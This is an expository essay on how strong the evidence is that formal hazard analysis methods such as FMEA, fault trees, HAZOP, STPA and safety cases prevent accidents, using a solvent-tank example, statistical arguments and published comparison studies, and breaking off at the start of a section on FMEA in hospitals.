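# How strong is the evidence that formal hazard analysis prevents accidents?

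## The methods and what it would take to show that they work

Formal hazard analysis uses a written, step-by-step procedure to search for ways a system could cause harm. Engineers carry it out on airliners, railways, and nuclear and chemical plants, and regulators in many of these industries require to see the results. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm if other conditions are also bad. For example, a tank overflowing with solvent is a hazard because a nearby spark could start a fire. The procedures include FMEA, fault tree analysis, HAZOP and STPA. Companies often use the results in a safety case, a document arguing that the system is safe enough to use.

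All of these methods find hazards, but it is much harder to show that using them leads to fewer accidents.

### Four methods on one tank

Suppose a small plant stores solvent in a tank. A road tanker pumps the solvent in through a hose and an automatic valve. When the tank is 90 per cent full, a level sensor sends a signal that closes the valve and sounds an alarm. An operator who hears the alarm checks that the flow has stopped and, if it has not, shuts a second valve by hand.

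In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each part or step can fail, then works forward to the effects of each failure.

| Part | How it fails | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level sensor | Reads too low | Valve stays open, alarm stays silent, tank overflows |
| Level sensor | Reads too high | Valve closes early, delivery stops short |
| Automatic valve | Sticks open | Alarm sounds, operator shuts the hand valve |
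| Alarm | Stays silent | No effect while the automatic valve works |
| Operator | Does not respond | No effect while the automatic valve works |

The first row matters most because a single faulty sensor disables both the valve and the alarm, so the operator, who looked like a backup, gets no warning. The remaining rows look harmless because ordinary FMEA considers failures one at a time, which is a weakness of the method. A stuck valve or a dead alarm alone causes no spill, but the two together do, and no row covers that combination.

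A fault tree starts from the other end. Engineers have drawn them since the early 1960s, when Watson at Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out the idea for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a manual for NASA, describe the procedure as stepping backward from an undesired "top event" to its causes. Under the top event the analyst draws the immediate causes. An AND gate joins them if all must occur together, an OR gate if any one is enough. The analyst then does the same for each cause until only failures of single parts remain. For the tank, write S for a sensor that reads low, V for a valve that sticks open, A for a silent alarm and O for an operator who does not act:

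overflow = (S or V) and (S or A or O)

This reduces to S alone, V with A, or V with O. Engineers call these the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event. The tree includes the sensor problem from the FMEA and the two pairs that the FMEA missed.

If each failure in the tree is given a probability, engineers can also calculate the probability of an overflow. Suppose the sensor reads low in 1 fill in 1,000, the valve sticks in 1 in 100, the alarm fails in 1 in 100, and the operator fails to act in 1 in 10. Adding the probabilities of the three cut sets gives 0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.001, or about two overflows per 1,000 fills. Giving the alarm its own independent sensor would reduce that to about 1.2 per 1,000. In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), engineers do this on a large scale, combining fault trees and failure data with event trees, which trace what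 could follow a first mishap, to calculate how often to expect accidents.

Fault trees grow quickly even for small systems. In *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, Andrews and Lunt analyze a tank with two level sensors, two switches, two relays and a push button, and find nine minimal cut sets. One is a single failure, a relay whose contacts stick closed and keep the pump running, and the other eight are pairs of failures.

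The arithmetic can look more complete than it is. Stamatelatos and colleagues point out that a fault tree covers only the faults the analyst judges realistic. They also warn that a single manufacturing defect or environmental weakness can disable several identical parts at once, so two sensors of the same make in the same sludge may not fail independently.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of engineers and operators goes through the drawings one pipe or vessel at a time, putting guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than" in front of flow, pressure, temperature or level. This may bring up hazards that don't require a broken part. At "more flow", someone may remember that the supplier has bought tankers with stronger pumps, so the level now rises from 90 per cent to the brim in four minutes instead of ten, leaving the operator less time to reach the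 hand valve. At "other than solvent", the team may think of a wrong delivery of a lighter liquid, in which the sensor's float sits too low and the signal comes late.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is the newest of the four methods. Analysts first draw the plant as a set of control loops, showing who or what gives each command and what information comes back. They then look for contexts in which it would be unsafe to give a command, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon. Such contexts can arise even when every part meets its specification. For example, the automatic valve is designed to reopen by itself when the level drops below 90 per cent. If the plant draws off solvent after the driver has unhooked the hose, the valve opens onto a bare pipe end and the tank drains onto the ground. The command to close the valve can also come too late. The sensor's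 software averages its readings over a minute so that ripples do not trip the valve, and during a fast fill the average lags behind the true level.

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook for STPA, give the Mars Polar Lander as an example of an accident of this kind. The spacecraft's software had to cut the descent engines on touchdown. Sensors on the landing legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them, so the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

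The methods overlap more than their names suggest. A HAZOP team that reached "reverse flow" could well have found the bare pipe end too, and an imaginative FMEA analyst might have worried about the averaging. The results depend partly on who uses a method, which complicates experiments that compare the methods. Leveson and Thomas state that in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods found and more, but Leveson devised STPA.

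A safety case is a different sort of thing. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, and the four methods supply some of the evidence. For the tank, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe for solvent deliveries of up to 500 litres a minute. Under it would stand narrower claims:

- No single failure causes an overflow. Evidence: the fault tree, redrawn with a second sensor for the alarm.
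- The operator can stop the flow in time. Evidence: timed drills, the slowest of which took three minutes, against four minutes from alarm to brim.
- The valve cannot reopen while the hose is off. Evidence: the new control logic and its test record.
- Deliveries stay under the flow limit. Evidence: a restrictor in the inlet pipe.

A reviewer can then go after particular steps. Do the two sensors fail independently? Did anyone run a drill at night?

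### From a finding to an accident that does not happen

In the shared sensor example, the analysis prevents a fire only if five things are true: the analyst finds the problem, managers judge it serious enough to spend money on, someone fits a second sensor, the second sensor works on the day the first one fails, and without it the tank would eventually have overflowed and caught fire.

Any of these can fail. The plant may file the worksheet and never act on it, because people there write such documents mainly for show. The new sensor may clog along with the old one. Or the tank might not have caught fire even without the analysis, because the night watchman always looks in during deliveries or because the insurer would have required a second sensor the following year.

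Most studies of hazard analysis produce finding evidence, which is evidence that a method identifies hazards, whether or not anyone then removes them. Two teams analyse the same design, and a researcher counts the hazards each team identifies. A better study uses the design of a system that has already had an accident, without telling the analysts about it. If they identify the cause, they have found at least one real hazard. But identifying a hazard is only the first step in preventing an accident. Auditors can check whether managers acted on the findings, and engineers can test a fix such as a new sensor, but nobody can observe in a single plant whether a fire would have happened without them. Showing that a method prevents accidents requires outcome evidence, which is evidence that accidents or injuries fell because the method was in use, judged against comparable plants that did not use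 it.

Outcome evidence also captures side effects that no one thinks to look for. A second sensor may give so many false alarms that operators stop responding to them, and engineers may spend time on worksheets that they used to spend on maintenance. But if accidents do not fall, the accident count alone does not show whether the method missed hazards or management ignored the ones it found.

### Too few accidents to count

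Serious accidents are rare, and a clean record proves less than people tend to assume. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of a formula that the Canadian statistician Hanley had published in 1983. If each trial carries a risk p, the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)^n. The highest risk still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

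(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so for n above about 30, the 95% upper limit on the accident rate is close to 3/n. By this "rule of three", if there are no accidents in n trials, the true rate is probably no higher than 3 in n. Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% or even 12%, depending on the series.

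A firm that has run 30 solvent tanks for ten years without a fire has 300 tank-years behind it. By the rule of three, it can be confident only that the rate is below one fire per 100 tank-years. Now suppose that tanks like these, with no hazard analysis at all, catch fire once in 1,000 tank-years. The firm then had about a 74 per cent chance of its clean record without doing anything. (The same rule shows why nobody can confirm from experience, before an airliner enters service, that it meets a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. That would take three billion hours without one.)

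Showing that a method *reduces* accidents is harder still, because it means comparing two small numbers. Say that hazard analysis halves the rate of fires, from one per 1,000 tank-years to one per 2,000. A researcher compares two equal groups of tanks, one with the analysis and one without. The researcher accepts a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the real one. With r₁ and r₂ for the two rates, the standard approximation for the tank-years needed in each group is

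(1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)² = 7.84 × 0.0015 / 0.00000025 ≈ 47,000

That makes a total of 94,000 tank-years. With 1,000 tanks, the study would last 94 years. If accidents were rarer, it would take even longer, because it requires about 47 accidents in the group without the analysis and 24 in the group with it, whatever the accident rate. A study could conceivably record that many chemical fires, grim as that would be, but not that many nuclear meltdowns.

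In *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a committee of the Transportation Research Board, part of the US National Academies, called the effect of safety rules inherently difficult to assess when the rules aim at failures that are already rare. In the closing chapter, *Summary Assessment*, the committee suggests that regulators and industry track near misses and other precursors instead. If a hundred tanks nearly overflow for every one that burns, a study of near misses could be a hundred times smaller than a study of fires. But the committee cautions that precursors may not follow the risk of major accidents closely enough to serve as binding targets. The number of reported near misses can also go up while a plant gets safer, because a firm that takes up hazard analysis usually starts encouraging its staff to report them at the same time.

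### Everything else that changes at the same time

Even with enough accidents to count, a researcher has to separate the effect of the analysis from the effects of other changes made around the same time. A firm may replace its mechanical floats with electronic sensors in the same year it commissions its first HAZOP. The regulator who demands the HAZOP probably also sends more inspectors and enforces other new rules. The demand often follows a notorious fire, which also prompts tank owners across the country to check their valves. Laws tend to come after a run of bad years, so some of the improvement that follows is just the accident rate returning to its average.

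Voluntary adoption also biases comparisons between firms. Firms that choose careful methods are often careful in general, and were already maintaining their valves before they adopted the methods. Comparing them with firms that never adopted any will therefore overstate the methods' effect.

Comparisons between countries are worse, because accident rates also depend on a country's technology, mix of industries, politics and culture. In *NYTimes*, a mailing-list thread among safety engineers about an opinion article in that newspaper, Leveson (2014) objected to crediting Britain's good workplace safety record to its use of safety cases. Leveson argued that Britain's advantage was at least a hundred years older than safety cases and went back to the Victorian response to exploding steam engines. By Leveson's figures, Britain also had about one offshore inspector per rig, while the United States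 had about 60 for 3,500 installations. If British rigs turned out to be safer, the reason might be the safety cases or the larger number of inspectors per rig.

Leveson also observed that the industries with the best accident records, such as civil aviation, follow prescriptive rules and do not use safety cases. This comparison has the same defect as the ones Leveson was criticising, since civil aviation differs from offshore drilling in many ways besides how it is regulated.

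Andrew Rae, a safety researcher then at the University of York, was on the other side of the safety case debate from Leveson but agreed with her about the evidence. He called the complexity of the confounding factors "ridiculous" and wrote that it was hard enough to work out who is safer, let alone why. Two years earlier, in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, Rae and McDermid (2012) had asked whether there could be any empirical basis for preferring one form of safety regulation to another, and reached no definite conclusion.

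In the message to the list, Rae also raised the question of what counts as using a method. Rae saw no reason why safety cases, done properly, should not do better than prescriptive rules, but doubted that any industry consistently did them properly, with rail as a possible exception. A car that is very safe below 40 miles an hour is not safe if everyone drives it at 50. Legislators need to know how well a method works as people actually practise it, which may be a good deal worse than how well it works in expert hands.

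Randomly assigning a requirement to firms would deal with most of these confounders, though a researcher would still have to wait for the 47 accidents. In the meantime, Rae proposed smaller experiments to test what sorts of error reviewers of a safety case catch, whether spelling out the argument helps them find its weaknesses, and whether telling them beforehand that a system is probably safe makes them worse at reviewing it. These questions are answerable, and they concern the early steps between a finding and a prevented accident.

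### How little anyone has evaluated

The rarity of accidents and confounding would explain why there is little evidence about outcomes, but not why researchers have done so little evaluation of any kind. In *The state of practice in system safety research evaluation*, Rae, Nicholson and Alexander (2010) sorted two years of papers from the IET System Safety conference. They found a few observational papers with strong evaluation and many papers offering guidance that nobody had evaluated. Most of the guidance papers did not give enough information for someone else to evaluate the advice later.

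Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) concluded in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* that safety science lacks an empirical basis for preferring any way of managing safety over any other. They describe a pattern in which industry adopts an idea before anyone has tested it, and researchers then spend decades elaborating it. They write that thousands of master's and doctoral theses each present a new method of hazard analysis. They say that STAMP, the theory of accidents behind STPA, has hardly changed since Leveson introduced it in 2004, and that nobody has found a case in which it and a rival systems theory make different, testable predictions. They also report that academics have discussed safety cases for twenty years with "a near-total absence of evaluation".

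The manifesto is a polemic and a self-described personal statement. On safety cases, though, it has support from some of the original safety case researchers, who co-wrote a 2016 cross-industry review that listed research on effectiveness as still to be done. The numerical estimates from risk assessments are in a similar position. *The science and superstition of quantitative risk assessment* (Rae, McDermid and Alexander, 2012) argues that logical reasoning supports the public's faith in these estimates but empirical evidence does not.

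Failing to measure accidents is harder to excuse where they are common. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025) summarises 53 reviews of attempts to make workplaces safer, mostly through measures such as training and protective equipment. It cites an estimate of 395 million non-fatal work injuries a year, yet only three of 90 evaluations of safety training measured accident or injury rates. Most studies across the reviews measured attitudes, safety culture or other intermediate results, usually without a theory of how these would lead to fewer injuries. The foundation also cautions that a lack of evidence that something works is not evidence that it fails. This caution applies to hazard analysis too.

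In 2015 the engineer Les Chambers suggested on the same mailing list that procedures should enter safety standards only after empirical verification. Ladkin (2015) objected in *Standards and Reform* that this rule would remove risk analysis from every safety standard, since nobody has ever shown that it makes a system less prone to dangerous failures. He could not think of one instance in which engineers had developed a system both with and without risk analysis and compared the results. The rule would also remove aviation's one-in-a-billion criterion and the inspection of software code.

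Ladkin's line about the missing comparison was meant to mock the demand that every procedure be proven first, although out of context it reads as an attack on risk analysis. A standard that met that demand would lose practices that hardly any engineer would give up. He was still serious that the comparison is missing. The joke works as an argument against abandoning hazard analysis, since an engineer who has found the shared sensor in the solvent tank does not need 94,000 tank-years of data to justify fitting another one. It is much less help to a regulator who has to choose between requiring STPA and requiring FMEA, or between paying for people to read safety cases and paying for more inspectors. There is a plausible argument for each of those options, and the budget may cover only one.

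## STPA compared with FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP

To test whether STPA finds more hazards than methods such as FMEA, researchers have compared the lists of hazards that different methods produce for the same design. They have also tested analysts on designs whose flaws had already caused problems in service. STPA does well in most of these studies, mainly at finding hazards in software and in how operators and automation interact.

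Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, writes that researchers have made very few scientific comparisons of STPA with HAZOP, more than twenty years after she introduced the theory behind STPA. She also complains that the published comparisons tend to be unfair to STPA. The HAZOP teams usually know their method well, while the STPA teams are often beginners who do the analysis badly, and the systems are often very simple. Her complaint is reasonable for some studies, but others have faults that favour STPA, including the one she rates highest.

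### Students in Stuttgart

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) ran what they believed was the first controlled experiment comparing STPA with FMEA and fault trees. They randomly divided 21 University of Stuttgart students into three groups of seven. The students knew something about embedded software but little about safety analysis. Each group analysed a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, and the equipment that warns airline pilots of a possible collision. The groups used a different method on each system, and each combination of method and system was assigned to one group.

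The students trained in a method for two hours and then had up to two hours to apply it. At the end of each session, the group merged its members' notes into one list of safety requirements for the software. For the train doors, a requirement might be that the controller never sends "open" while the train is moving.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured effectiveness by the number of requirements on the list, which they called recall, and by the number of different types of requirement, which they called coverage. They expressed both as a share of what all three methods produced. The averages were:

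| | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Coverage | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

STPA scored higher on effectiveness than FMEA (p = 0.021) and fault trees (p = 0.001), and FMEA scored narrowly higher than fault trees (p = 0.044). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the methods were equal. STPA also took significantly longer than FMEA (p = 0.006) and fault trees (p = 0.002). The students rated the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

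Recall normally means the share of the real hazards that someone found. Nobody had a list of the real hazards here, so the researchers divided the number of requirements each group found by the total for all the groups. The three averages in the table add up to exactly 100 per cent. They would add up to more if two groups had found the same requirement and the researchers had counted it once in the total. So either the groups never overlapped, which is hard to believe when they were all analysing a train door, or the researchers counted duplicates separately. In both cases the figure measures each method's share of all the requirements written down. The STPA groups wrote down about 36 per cent more than the FMEA groups and nearly twice as many as the fault tree groups, but these figures don't show whether any group missed something important.

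This way of scoring also weakens the significance tests. They use nine merged lists, three for each method, and the three methods' shares on each system must add up to one. A long STPA list therefore lowers the other two scores, but the standard test assumes the scores are independent.

Fault tree analysis was bound to produce less text because each tree starts from a single accident. A group that draws one tree will rarely write as much as a group that goes through every command in the system. The marking scheme also favoured STPA somewhat, because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took their types of requirement partly from a NASA guidebook and partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws. They were also working with Leveson at the time, and the three published an STPA-based approach to software safety that same year.

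The time limit may have put STPA at a disadvantage. Its groups used 116 of their 120 minutes on average, so some had probably not finished. But they also took 23 per cent longer than the FMEA groups to produce 36 per cent more requirements, so they produced only about 10 per cent more per minute.

The experiment supports the modest claim that beginners who spend an afternoon on a software problem write down more requirements with STPA. It doesn't show whether practising engineers would too, and Abdulkhaleq and Wagner acknowledge that students may not represent them.

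### One car, two analysts

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) got a different result in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, a case study led from Lund University in Sweden. They analysed a forward collision avoidance system, which warns a driver of an obstacle and brakes the car if the driver does not respond. Sulaman had already applied STPA to the system for an earlier study. Beer, who had not looked at the results, then carried out an FMEA using the same documents. Each took as long as he wanted, and they estimated afterwards that the two analyses had taken about the same time.

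In a comparison by Sulaman and colleagues, STPA identified 22 hazards and FMEA 21. Thirteen were common to both, nine came only from STPA and eight only from FMEA, and they conclude that the methods give similar results. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for late or missing signals between parts. Neither analyst found any human errors, perhaps because the system involves little human input.

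FMEA also found about as many software problems as STPA, although critics often say it cannot deal with software. Beer used both ordinary FMEA and a version adapted for software, so part of the disagreement may be about which version people mean.

The eight hazards that only FMEA found count against a claim made by STPA's advocates. The *STPA Primer*, an introductory manual, describes the causes that STPA identifies as "a superset of those identified by other techniques", and Leveson and Thomas claim much the same in their handbook. One of the eight hazards was a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which Beer gave a risk score of 80 out of 125, the highest in his analysis. Another was an attacker impersonating one of the car's measuring devices.

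A defender of STPA could reply that, in principle, a perfect analyst using it would eventually find everything FMEA finds, because STPA's theory of accidents covers failed parts as well as other causes. That may well be true, but if a law required STPA, ordinary analysts would carry it out, and they might miss some of those findings.

The defender could also point out that Sulaman had taken up STPA partly to learn about it, while Beer had experience of analysing safety-critical systems. Leveson's complaint about inexperienced teams is fair here. Because only one person applied each method, we can't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The study still counts against the superset claim, since one serious counterexample is enough to damage it. It is much weaker evidence that the two methods are equally good.

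### What a longer list is worth

Even the number of hazards found by STPA alone in the Lund study depends on how they are counted. Two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each, so 13 FMEA hazards matched only 11 STPA hazards. The figure of nine comes from subtracting the 13 matched FMEA hazards from the 22 STPA hazards. Counting the unmatched STPA hazards in the study's matching table gives 11.

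Three of those 11 are closely related. In each, a false signal makes the car brake unnecessarily; the signal comes from the collision controller in one, the brake controller in another and the brake system in the third. Another analyst might have listed them as one hazard or as six, and either would have been correct and made no difference to the car's safety.

The same thing would happen with the solvent tank. One team writes "level sensor reads low", while another writes separate entries for sludge on the float, a damaged cable, a wrong calibration and a lighter liquid. The second team has four findings instead of one, but a second sensor of a different type might deal with most of them at once. A third team could fill ten pages without noticing that the valve and the alarm share a sensor. That team would come first in a comparison based on counting findings, but its analysis would not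 prevent the fire.

Counting findings also gives a method credit for false alarms. Someone has to decide whether each entry is real and perhaps change the design, which takes time away from other entries. Sulaman and colleagues define an effective method as one that finds many relevant hazards and few irrelevant ones. That is a better standard than Stuttgart's, but it is hard to apply without an independent list of the system's actual hazards.

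The total number of failures a method finds can also hide differences that would matter to a buyer. Sulaman and colleagues describe an experiment by Stålhane and Sindre (2007) that compared FMEA with misuse cases, a method that starts from the ways people might use a system wrongly. Misuse cases did better on failures involving users, while FMEA did better on failures in the system's inner workings. Adding the two kinds of failure together could easily have made the methods look equal.

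### A fire that the HAZOP team did not foresee

Testing whether analysts find a flaw that later caused an accident avoids most of these problems. Leveson considers one such study, at a fertilizer plant, the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP. Jamal, Arif, Arooj and Thomas presented it at a 2022 safety symposium of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. In the abstract, included in MIT's list of STPA publications, they describe it as a blind study by independent expert teams.

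By Leveson's account, a multidisciplinary HAZOP team analysed the plant's carbon dioxide removal system before it went into operation. The team's leaders had decades of experience, and other people reviewed the results for gaps. The analysis produced 436 actions, most of them about interlocks, alarms, control actions, procedures and conditions such as "no flow". The plant later had a hydrogen fire. None of the 436 actions covered a missing piece of valve logic that contributed to the fire. This logic should have cut off the supply of seal gas when the methanator, the reactor that turns leftover carbon oxides into methane, shut itself down.

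An STPA team then analysed the same system without knowing about the fire, using only information from before the plant started up. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and knew the system less well. Its recommendations included the corrections the plant made only after the fire.

The result makes sense because STPA looks directly for missing commands. The plant could be in danger even if every part worked as its designers intended, because nobody had specified a command it needed. Leveson lists similar gaps in the HAZOP, including missing logic in automatic controllers, conflicting commands from two controllers, and operators' mistaken assumptions about the automation.

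This is still a single plant, and the way such a case is chosen puts HAZOP at a serious disadvantage. The researchers needed an accident that the original analysis had failed to prevent, so HAZOP had missed the flaw before the comparison began. If the HAZOP team had found the flaw and the plant had fixed it, there would have been no fire to study. Some of the 436 actions may have prevented other fires. An STPA team might have missed some of those hazards, but a study that starts from accidents would not show this.

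A second team also has an advantage whatever method it uses. Suppose any competent team finds a random 70 per cent of the flaws in a design. If a researcher takes ten flaws that the first team missed, a second team using the same method will find about seven of them, compared with none for the first team. In practice some flaws are harder for every team to find, so a second HAZOP team would probably find fewer than seven, but it would still find some. Giving a fresh HAZOP team the original documents would show how many, but Leveson does not mention such a team.

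The teams were also unequal, which makes the result harder to interpret. The STPA team's smaller size and shorter time seem to make its success more impressive, but being outsiders may have helped it. People who know a plant well often share its designers' assumptions, while outsiders ask naive questions that are sometimes the right ones. The STPA team could also ask people at the plant about the system, provided that the questions came out of the analysis and the answers relied on material from before the accident. Even so, someone who knew how the accident happened may have answered a question about the seal gas valve with unusual care.

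Leveson gives no total for the STPA team's recommendations to compare with HAZOP's 436. The total matters because acting on recommendations takes time. If each took an engineer half a day, HAZOP's list would take 218 working days. A decisive recommendation is worth much more to a plant manager in a list of 50 than in a list of 2,000.

Thomas, the fourth author, also wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson. That's no reason to dismiss the result, since new methods are usually first tested by people who believe in them. Sulaman and colleagues observed in 2017 that this was also true of earlier comparisons of STPA with methods such as FMEA. In one comparison they describe, Fleming and colleagues applied STPA to a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean. Here too, STPA came after the other analyses, and it identified 19 safety requirements missing from the two official ones.

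Newer work has mostly applied STPA to more systems. In a 2025 master's thesis on the same MIT list, Wataru Suzuki applies it to the semi-automatic trains planned for Japan's Tokaido high-speed line. In one resulting scenario, a train departs while a passenger stands undetected between the train and the platform doors, although no part has failed. In the abstract, Suzuki suggests that traditional methods "might overlook" hazards of this kind. Perhaps they would, but a HAZOP team that included a platform guard might identify this one quickly.

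### Tests at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looked into STPA because companies were starting to use it in safety submissions that NRC staff would have to review. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) describes a trial with 59 NRC staff, from summer hires to engineers with more than 20 years' experience. They attended six seminars, four workshops and a discussion. In one seminar, each participant analysed a real control system alone. In the workshops, they worked in random groups of two to eight on two real systems from the nuclear industry.

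All these systems had flaws that professional teams using standard methods had missed and that later led to real events. Thomas told the participants this only after they had finished. Every group found real flaws, and groups of about four or more did so most consistently.

This is encouraging about how quickly engineers can learn STPA, but it does not fit well with Leveson's explanation that STPA does poorly in some studies because the analysts were inexperienced. If people still taking the course can find flaws that professionals missed, inexperience cannot be such a handicap, at least when an expert is available to answer questions about the method, as one was here.

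The trial shares the fertilizer study's main weakness as a comparison, because it used only flaws that the older methods had missed. It also had no parallel groups looking for the same flaws with FMEA, a fault tree or just a sceptical reading of the design. The participants had just spent several sessions on examples of accidents caused by hidden interactions, which must have given them a good idea of what to look for. Thomas reports that the groups found key flaws, but not how many of their other suggestions were wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration and Thomas published a similar evaluation in 2024, in which experts from several aviation authorities and NASA learned STPA and tried it on real systems.

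The NRC staff judged STPA a good complement to their existing reviews, and everyone who answered the survey at the end of the seminars reported understanding it. But in the chapter of the report that they wrote themselves, the staff said they did not know which factors determine the quality of an STPA and had no criteria for judging whether the people who performed one were competent.

Nuclear plants often protect themselves against software faults by having a second system of a different design, so that the same fault cannot disable both. The staff worried most that a company might propose to leave out the second system on the grounds that an STPA had identified all the significant hazards. They believed that current ways of verifying a design would not be adequate in that case. The same concern applies to any method with a reputation for thoroughness. If regulators accept an analysis in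 place of a physical safeguard, a plant's risk could rise even though its analysis has improved.

In 2023 the NRC ran a longer exercise, described in *Lessons Learned in Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a Nuclear Facility* (Gutierrez, Cook and colleagues, 2024). A team of staff met weekly for five months, with a facilitator, to analyse the digital protection system of a reactor whose developer had withdrawn the design. The documents were extensive but left out much of what STPA needs, above all how the operators would run the plant. One analyst, considering what would happen if an operator stopped a task too soon, wrote that the operator presumably had to make certain checks at some point, but that the team had not yet found that point in the documents. A regulator that wanted to review STPA properly would have to ask companies for different documents and train its own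 staff.

NRC staff were no keener to require FMEA, the older method, for software. They had earlier consulted experts on software FMEA and identified six versions of it. The NRC reported that staff did not find a sound technical basis for requiring companies to perform an analysis like any of the six.

### Using two methods together

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a power industry research organization, also compared methods for digital control systems in nuclear plants, including FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and STPA, according to a summary from the Idaho National Laboratory. Thomas cites EPRI's 2013 report as evidence, from researchers who did not develop STPA, that STPA can be more effective than FMEA and fault trees for hazards with systemic causes. But according to an NRC account of a later presentation of EPRI's work, the presenters compared the strengths of six approaches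 and concluded that none was sufficient alone, so engineers had to combine several.

STPA may be the best single method for finding a missing command and still be a poor way to work out which of 500 hazards deserves attention first. *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees*, by Williams and Clark of Sandia National Laboratories, describes a method from EPRI's research that combines STPA with fault trees. An analyst uses STPA to find unsafe commands and then adds them to an ordinary fault tree as further causes.

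Williams and Clark try this on a laboratory rig that pumps water through a cooling tank under the control of several small computers. An ordinary fault tree for the tank draining has seven basic events, such as a pump failing to start. With the unsafe commands from STPA added, the tree has 30 events and 176 cut sets. Only 12 of the cut sets consist entirely of hardware failures, while more than half consist entirely of unsafe commands from digital devices. The tree also shows that two devices, the operators' computer and a network switch, could each drain the tank without anything else going wrong.

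An STPA alone would have identified the unsafe commands, but it would not have sorted them this way. The fault tree shows which two devices matter most, and that engineers can ignore the fan controller if they are concerned only about a drained tank. The combined tree lacks believable probabilities because nobody knows how often a network switch will send the wrong command. Williams and Clark give each unsafe command a probability of one, solely so that the software can sort the results.

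The staff in the NRC's trial came to a similar view of PRA. They noted that it had identified design problems in the past but represents software only very simply, and they regarded STPA as a complement to it. Judging by the comparisons so far, it seems most sensible to treat STPA as a complement to the other older methods too. STPA leads engineers to ask about commands, timing and mistaken beliefs. FMEA and HAZOP teams often leave these out, and the fertilizer plant is a believable example of what can happen as a result. The evidence that STPA can replace the older methods is much weaker, and the eight extra hazards in the Lund study count against replacing them.

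### How many accidents it would take to tell the methods apart

All of this evidence is about finding flaws, not preventing accidents. The Stuttgart students' requirements were not used in any train, and Sulaman and Beer based the car they analyzed on patents and published papers. At the fertilizer plant and in the NRC's trial, the owners had learned of the flaws from real incidents before any STPA team arrived. Jamal and colleagues write in the abstract of the fertilizer study that STPA's recommendations "would have prevented the real adverse events". Prevention would have required the managers to pick the seal gas recommendation out of a long list, pay for it and get the new logic right, which they might have done. Nobody has compared accidents at plants that used STPA with accidents at similar plants that used HAZOP.

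Comparing accident rates between FMEA users and STPA users would be even harder than comparing solvent tanks with and without hazard analysis, because the two methods overlap so much. Suppose FMEA users find 80 per cent of the problems that would otherwise cause accidents and STPA users find 90 per cent, which would be a large advantage. If both groups fix half of what they find, FMEA prevents 40 per cent of accidents and STPA prevents 45 per cent, so there are 55 accidents among STPA users for every 60 among FMEA users.

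By the same formula, a researcher would need about 2,200 accidents in the FMEA group and 2,000 in the STPA group, whereas 47 and 24 were enough for the tanks. Only near misses happen often enough to reach the larger counts.

By the same calculation, a regulator might prevent more accidents by getting companies to fix more of the hazards they find than by getting them to switch to STPA. If companies kept using FMEA but fixed three quarters of the hazards they found instead of half, they would prevent 60 per cent of accidents, compared with 45 per cent if they switched to STPA and still fixed half. These percentages are invented, and the real ones could be quite different. None of the comparisons of STPA with the older methods measures the share of hazards that companies fix.

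Leveson does make a claim about outcomes in the abstract of a January 2026 white paper on MIT's list, about safety in healthcare. She writes that many industries, particularly aviation, use an approach based on systems theory "to significantly decrease accident rates". Airlines have become far safer, but their accident rate had been falling for decades before Leveson introduced her theory in 2004. During those decades, manufacturers were certifying airliners with fault trees and FMEA.

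## FMEA and safety cases in hospitals

Hospitals should be one of the easier places to test whether formal hazard analysis prevents harm, because mistakes are so common there. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, a doctoral thesis at the University of London, cites a review of British patient records that found an adverse event rate of 10.8 per cent, with about half of the events preventable. At that rate, a researcher could collect enough cases in months instead of decades. Yet most research on FMEA in hospitals describes how teams carried it out, and the most careful tests check whether two teams get the same results.

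### How FMEA reached the wards

American hospitals borrowed FMEA from aerospace companies and car makers. In the mid-1990s the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit, recommended it for preventing drug errors. In 2001 the Department of Veterans Affairs designed a version for healthcare and introduced it at all 163 of its health centres. According to Shebl, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, took notice of this. That same year the commission began requiring hospitals to do at least one proactive risk assessment of a high-risk process every year. A society of hospital risk managers then sent a video and worksheets on the healthcare version to the chief executive of every hospital in the country.

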